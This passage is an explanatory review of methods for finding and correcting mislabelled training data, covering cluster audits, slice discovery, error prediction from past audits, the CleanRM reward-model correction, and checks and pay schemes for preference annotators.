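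Separate chat models may learn the same errors from human feedback if the people giving it reward confident falsehoods or dislike refusals. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training with less human input, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that correlated errors become more dangerous as feedback relies less on independent evidence.

The Alpaca results are weak evidence that GPT-4o shares human annotators' errors. Training on its labels gave about the same accuracy as training on labels from individual people (65.2 and 65.5 per cent), and Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to train GPT-4o limits its judgement. But similar accuracy doesn't prove that GPT-4o and the annotators made the same mistakes. Showing that would require comparing their errors item by item.

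A pretrained model without chat training, such as those ICM uses, avoids this source and may be the more independent checker. But it has still learned people's misconceptions from the text they wrote. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect even the successful simple methods to reveal what a very capable model has learned that people don't know, because these methods may fail where a human belief is consistent, prominent and wrong.

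## How should a small number of trusted checks be used?

An expert who knows the task can settle questions that neither the annotators' labels nor another model can reliably settle, such as whether sarcastic insults count as abuse. But experts usually have time for only a few hundred items, so it matters which ones they check and how they interpret the results.

### Auditing by cluster

Suppose annotators mislabelled 90 per cent of one group of 2,000 similar items in a dataset of 100,000, and 2 per cent of the rest. That makes 3,760 wrong labels, or 3.8 per cent of the dataset. An expert who checks 500 random items will find about 19 errors, and from that figure alone the dataset looks slightly noisy.

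About ten of the 500 items belong to the bad group, and about nine of those ten are wrong. To see this, someone has to sort the results by group, and clustering can supply the groups without using any trusted labels. Suppose a program divides the items into 50 clusters of 2,000, and one cluster happens to match the bad group:

| | Items checked | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster that matches the bad group | 10 | 9 |
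| The other 49 clusters together | 490 | 10 |

Chance does not plausibly explain the nine errors. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the probability that at least one of the other 49 clusters would have three or more errors in ten checks is only about 4 per cent.

If the bad group has only 200 items, a random audit of 500 items includes about one of them on average, and there is a 37 per cent chance that it includes none. Checking ten items from every cluster also takes 500 checks, but it includes ten items from the bad group if that group has its own cluster. The raw error rate from these checks is too high, because the small cluster gets 2 per cent of the checks but holds 0.2 per cent of the items. The expert would again find about 19 errors in 500 checks, or 3.8 per cent, although the true error rate is now 2.2 per cent. Weighting each cluster's error rate by the cluster's size corrects this.

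Three checks, rather than ten, are enough to flag a cluster this bad. If the data is split into 150 clusters and three labels are checked in each, at least two of the three will be wrong 97 per cent of the time in the bad cluster and 0.1 per cent of the time in an ordinary one. This uses 450 of the 500 checks and leaves 50 to confirm the suspicion. Smaller clusters are also more likely to isolate a small group of mislabelled examples.

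Checking by cluster helps only if the errors are concentrated in particular clusters. If the embedding groups comments by topic and the 2,000 bad items are spread evenly over all 50 clusters, every cluster has an error rate of 3.8 per cent and grouping gains nothing. Grouping can also fail when the bad items share a cluster with many ordinary ones. If the 200 bad items sit in a cluster with 1,800 ordinary items, the cluster's error rate is about 11 per cent and ten checks find about one error. Ten checks in each of the ordinary clusters will also find at least one error in about nine of them.

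### Using the errors to form the groups

Slice discovery uses errors to form the groups. It searches for slices, or sets of items with something in common, on which a model does unusually badly. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) looks for attributes that sharply raise the error rate among items of the same class. These methods need the correct label for every item they examine, so they are not unsupervised.

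*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) places items in an embedding shared by images and text, then fits a mixture model that groups similar items on which the classifier makes similar mistakes. Because the embedding also covers text, the method can find a phrase that describes each group. In tests on 1,235 known slices, it found 36 per cent of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

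*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) uses a classifier that first predicts readable concepts, such as a bird's size or the background, and then predicts the class from those concepts. The method takes only the items the classifier got wrong and finds the concepts that most affect its predictions. It then clusters the items by their scores for those concepts, favouring groups in which the classifier mispredicted the same concepts.

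They tested it on four image datasets, each with two known problem groups. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear against water, so classifiers tend to fail on waterbirds photographed on land. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of a slice's ten most typical items that belong to the problem group, and the second is the same share for the whole slice.

| Dataset | K-means | Domino | CB-SLICE |
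|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 9% / 3% | 62% / 24% | 83% / 76% |
| CelebA (faces) | 12% / 13% | 64% / 53% | 84% / 66% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 15% / 16% | 86% / 40% | 91% / 86% |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 8% / 7% | 41% / 2% | 100% / 95% |

Anyone who wants to relabel a whole slice needs to know how much of it comes from the problem group. On Waterbirds, most of Domino's typical examples came from that group, but three quarters of the slice did not.

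K-means did badly, and Konforti and colleagues suggest this is because it does not use the errors. The audit by cluster may have the same weakness, since it also forms its clusters without them. The comparison put k-means at a disadvantage, though, because it had at most 20 clusters and also had to sort correctly classified items. CB-SLICE needs concept annotations, such as 112 bird features for Waterbirds, and its scores may not carry over to messier data. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that most benchmarks for slice discovery use image classification with simplified misleading correlations.

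These studies looked for a model's mistakes. To find annotators' mistakes, one could treat the annotators' labels as the predictions and the experts' labels as the truth. But the 500 checks in the example produce only about 19 errors, which is very few to cluster, so it makes more sense to cluster the data first and then count the errors in each cluster.

### Predicting errors from past audits

An organisation that audits its annotators regularly can train a model on the results. Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023) did this at Apple in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation*, using 42,611 audited tasks in which 751 annotators had rated how well search results for music, videos and apps matched a query.

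The model predicts whether a label is wrong, but not what the correct label is. Its inputs include the annotator's recent error rate and experience, the time spent on the task, the label given, and features of the query such as its popularity. It achieved a moderate AUC of 0.75 for music and 0.65 for videos and apps, but the 100 music tasks it ranked highest were over four times as likely to contain an error as random ones. Finding 80 per cent of the errors took about 3,000 audits instead of 5,000.

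Such a model learns from experts' corrections, so it can in principle learn to recognise an error that most annotators make, but only if its inputs describe the affected items. None of Apple's inputs would identify sarcasm, and annotators' past performance and experience were among the strongest predictors. Apple's model is therefore probably better at finding unreliable annotators than at finding a misunderstanding that all annotators share.

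Peters and colleagues also warn that auditing the riskiest tasks makes the overall error rate look too high, so a team still needs some random checks. They recommend showing auditors the selected tasks in random order, because auditors may judge labels more harshly if they know the most suspicious ones come first.

### Training a reward model with a few clean labels

Instead of searching for wrong labels, a team can use trusted ones to adjust how much a model learns from the rest. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, do this for reward models trained on ratings of single responses as good (1) or bad (0), not on preference pairs. For each response $x$, a network estimates $\mu(x)$, the probability that annotators label a good response "bad", and $\nu(x)$, the probability that they label a bad one "good". The corrected version of a label $r$ is then

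$$\hat r = \frac{r-\nu(x)}{1-\mu(x)-\nu(x)}$$

With $\mu = 0.3$ and $\nu = 0.1$, a "good" label becomes 1.5 and a "bad" label becomes −0.17. Both values fall outside the range 0 to 1, but they average to 1 for a truly good response (0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 ≈ 1) and to 0 for a truly bad one.

CleanRM learns the two rates by matching noisy items with clean ones using optimal transport, which finds the matching between two distributions with the smallest total distance. The distance between two items is small if their responses have similar embeddings and the corrected label is close to the clean one. The network adjusts its rates to reduce the total distance. The reward model then trains on all the noisy items with a similarly corrected loss, which on average equals the loss on correct labels if the estimated rates are right.

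The clean labels made up 5 per cent of each training set, which for HelpSteer is fewer than 2,000 of about 37,000 responses. The table shows R², the share of the variation in correct test labels that a reward model explains. A negative value means the model does worse than always predicting the average.

| Method | Uses clean labels? | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
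| No correction | no | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| SelectiveRM, best without clean labels | no | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| TrainRef, best earlier method with them | yes | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | yes | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

CleanRM's lead is consistent but small. The two methods in the middle rows are almost level, so clean labels help less than one might expect. Estimating a separate risk for each item mattered more. When CleanRM used one error rate for the whole dataset, its R² on HelpSteer fell to 0.10. Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train the language model Qwen3-8B. Its safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.67 without correction, 0.75 with TrainRef and 0.79 with CleanRM.

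The noise in these tests was artificial. Another reward model's predictions determined each label's chance of being flipped, and the "correct" labels for UltraFeedback were GPT-4's scores. Human errors may follow patterns that are harder to handle.

CleanRM needs far more trusted labels than the 50 or so validation pairs that sufficed for influence functions, but users don't have to know the direction of the bias beforehand. It is less suited to groups where most labels are wrong. If annotators call 90 per cent of the good responses of some kind "bad" and 2 per cent of the bad ones "good", each "good" label gets a weight of 12.25, and training depends heavily on a few correct labels. If they mislabel every good response of that kind, the method has no correct "good" labels to amplify, and its requirement that $\mu + \nu$ be less than 1 is not met.

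### Checking and paying preference annotators

Experts can also check annotators instead of items. For preference data this takes many checks, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show with a simple model. An annotator judges a share $\eta$ of the pairs carefully and decides the rest by a coin toss. Careful people still disagree, so a label that differs from the expert's is weak evidence of carelessness. The probability that the two agree is

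$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1+\bar c\,\eta}{2}$$

where $\bar c$ is the average of $4(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12)$, and $p$ and $p_e$ are the probabilities that a careful annotator and the expert prefer the first response.

They propose self-consistency monitoring instead, which shows annotators some pairs twice and counts how often each annotator repeats their choice. The table applies their formulas to three invented cases. The last column gives the approximate number of checks needed to tell the two annotators apart with a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction.

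| Check | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if careful 80% of the time | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, close pairs (70 to 30) | 58.0% | 56.4% | 10,000 |
| Expert, clear pairs (95 to 5) | 90.5% | 82.4% | 190 |
| Repeated pairs (careful choices recur 95% of the time) | 95.0% | 86.0% | 110 |

An expert who knew exactly how divided people were on each pair could do better than counting agreements. Liu and colleagues calculate that even this ideal test would need about 100 to 500 checks per annotator on three of four real preference datasets. Doing that many checks every week would be impractical if an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week. The test would need far fewer checks on the fourth dataset, where most preferences are clear.

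Checking annotators with repeated pairs requires no expert, but it cannot detect systematic error. The model treats carelessness as unrelated to a pair's content. An annotator who always picks the longer response or consistently rewards confident falsehoods would get a perfect score.

Liu and colleagues then ask how to base annotators' pay on the checks. A bonus contract adds a fixed sum if the annotator passes a threshold, while a linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checks passed. They compare both with an ideal in which the company can observe the annotator's care directly. With $n$ checks, the company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for the bonus and $1/n$ for linear pay, and they prove that no contract can improve on the $1/n$ rate. Going from 100 to 400 checks therefore cuts the loss to about 44 per cent of its former size with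 a bonus and to 25 per cent with linear pay. These results come from theory and simulation, so how real annotators would respond is an open question.

### Relabel, remove or rewrite?

When an expert checks ten labels from a cluster of 2,000 and finds nine wrong, the team has to decide what to do with the whole cluster. No study seems to compare relabelling, removal and new instructions on the same confirmed pattern, so the evidence for each comes from different settings.

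Relabelling has the best support. Movva and colleagues made a reward model much safer by flipping 1,000 votes against refusals, and Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala corrected thousands of name boundaries with a script. If there are only two classes, flipping every label in the example's bad group would correct 1,800 labels and spoil 200, cutting the group's error rate from 90 to 10 per cent. But if the same 1,800 errors were in a mixed group of 8,000 items, flipping every label would do harm, raising the number of wrong labels to 6,200. The expert should therefore check random members of the group, not just the most typical ones, before anyone flips its labels.

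Removal is safer if the right labels are unclear or the items themselves are poor. In PrefCleanBench, removing individually suspect pairs usually worked better than flipping them, but most of those pairs had not been confirmed as mislabeled. Removing a whole group also leaves the model with no examples of that kind to learn from. A filter trained without any sarcastic comments no longer learns that they are harmless, but it doesn't learn that they are abusive either.

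Rewriting the instructions prevents the error from recurring but doesn't change existing labels, so the team still has to correct or remove the wrong ones. If the instructions were right and annotators didn't follow them, feedback may be enough. According to Scale AI's *Training data quantity is no panacea*, inexperienced workers tended to draw boxes that were too large but learned to draw tighter ones after feedback from simple models. This is an annotation company's account of its own practice, not a controlled test.

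Any remedy should be tested on a fresh sample. If 30 new checks in the relabelled group reveal no errors, the group's error rate is probably below 10 per cent.

### When the experts share the error

At Apple, experts who had helped to develop the guidelines counted a label as an error if it breached them. Such an audit can find annotators who misapply a guideline, but not a guideline that is wrong. If the experts also think that sarcastic insults are harmless, they will find no errors in that cluster, and any model trained on their corrections will learn to treat the cluster's labels as correct. Pay that rose linearly with agreement with the experts would reward annotators for repeating the mistake.

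Expert checks can still reveal an error that the experts partly share. If the experts recognise only three in ten of the wrong labels, they will report about three errors among the ten items from the bad cluster, compared with almost none in an ordinary one. It helps if two experts with different training work separately and don't see the existing labels, which might influence them.

If all the experts share the error, only evidence that doesn't depend on their judgement can expose it. For photographs of skin, a biopsy can show that a mole everyone called harmless was malignant. For blog posts, the bloggers' own reports of their sex served the same purpose. For sarcastic comments, no such test exists if "abusive" means whatever a website's rules prohibit, because the people who write the rules decide the correct label. If "abusive" means hurtful to the person the comment is aimed at, the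 team can ask people who received such comments.
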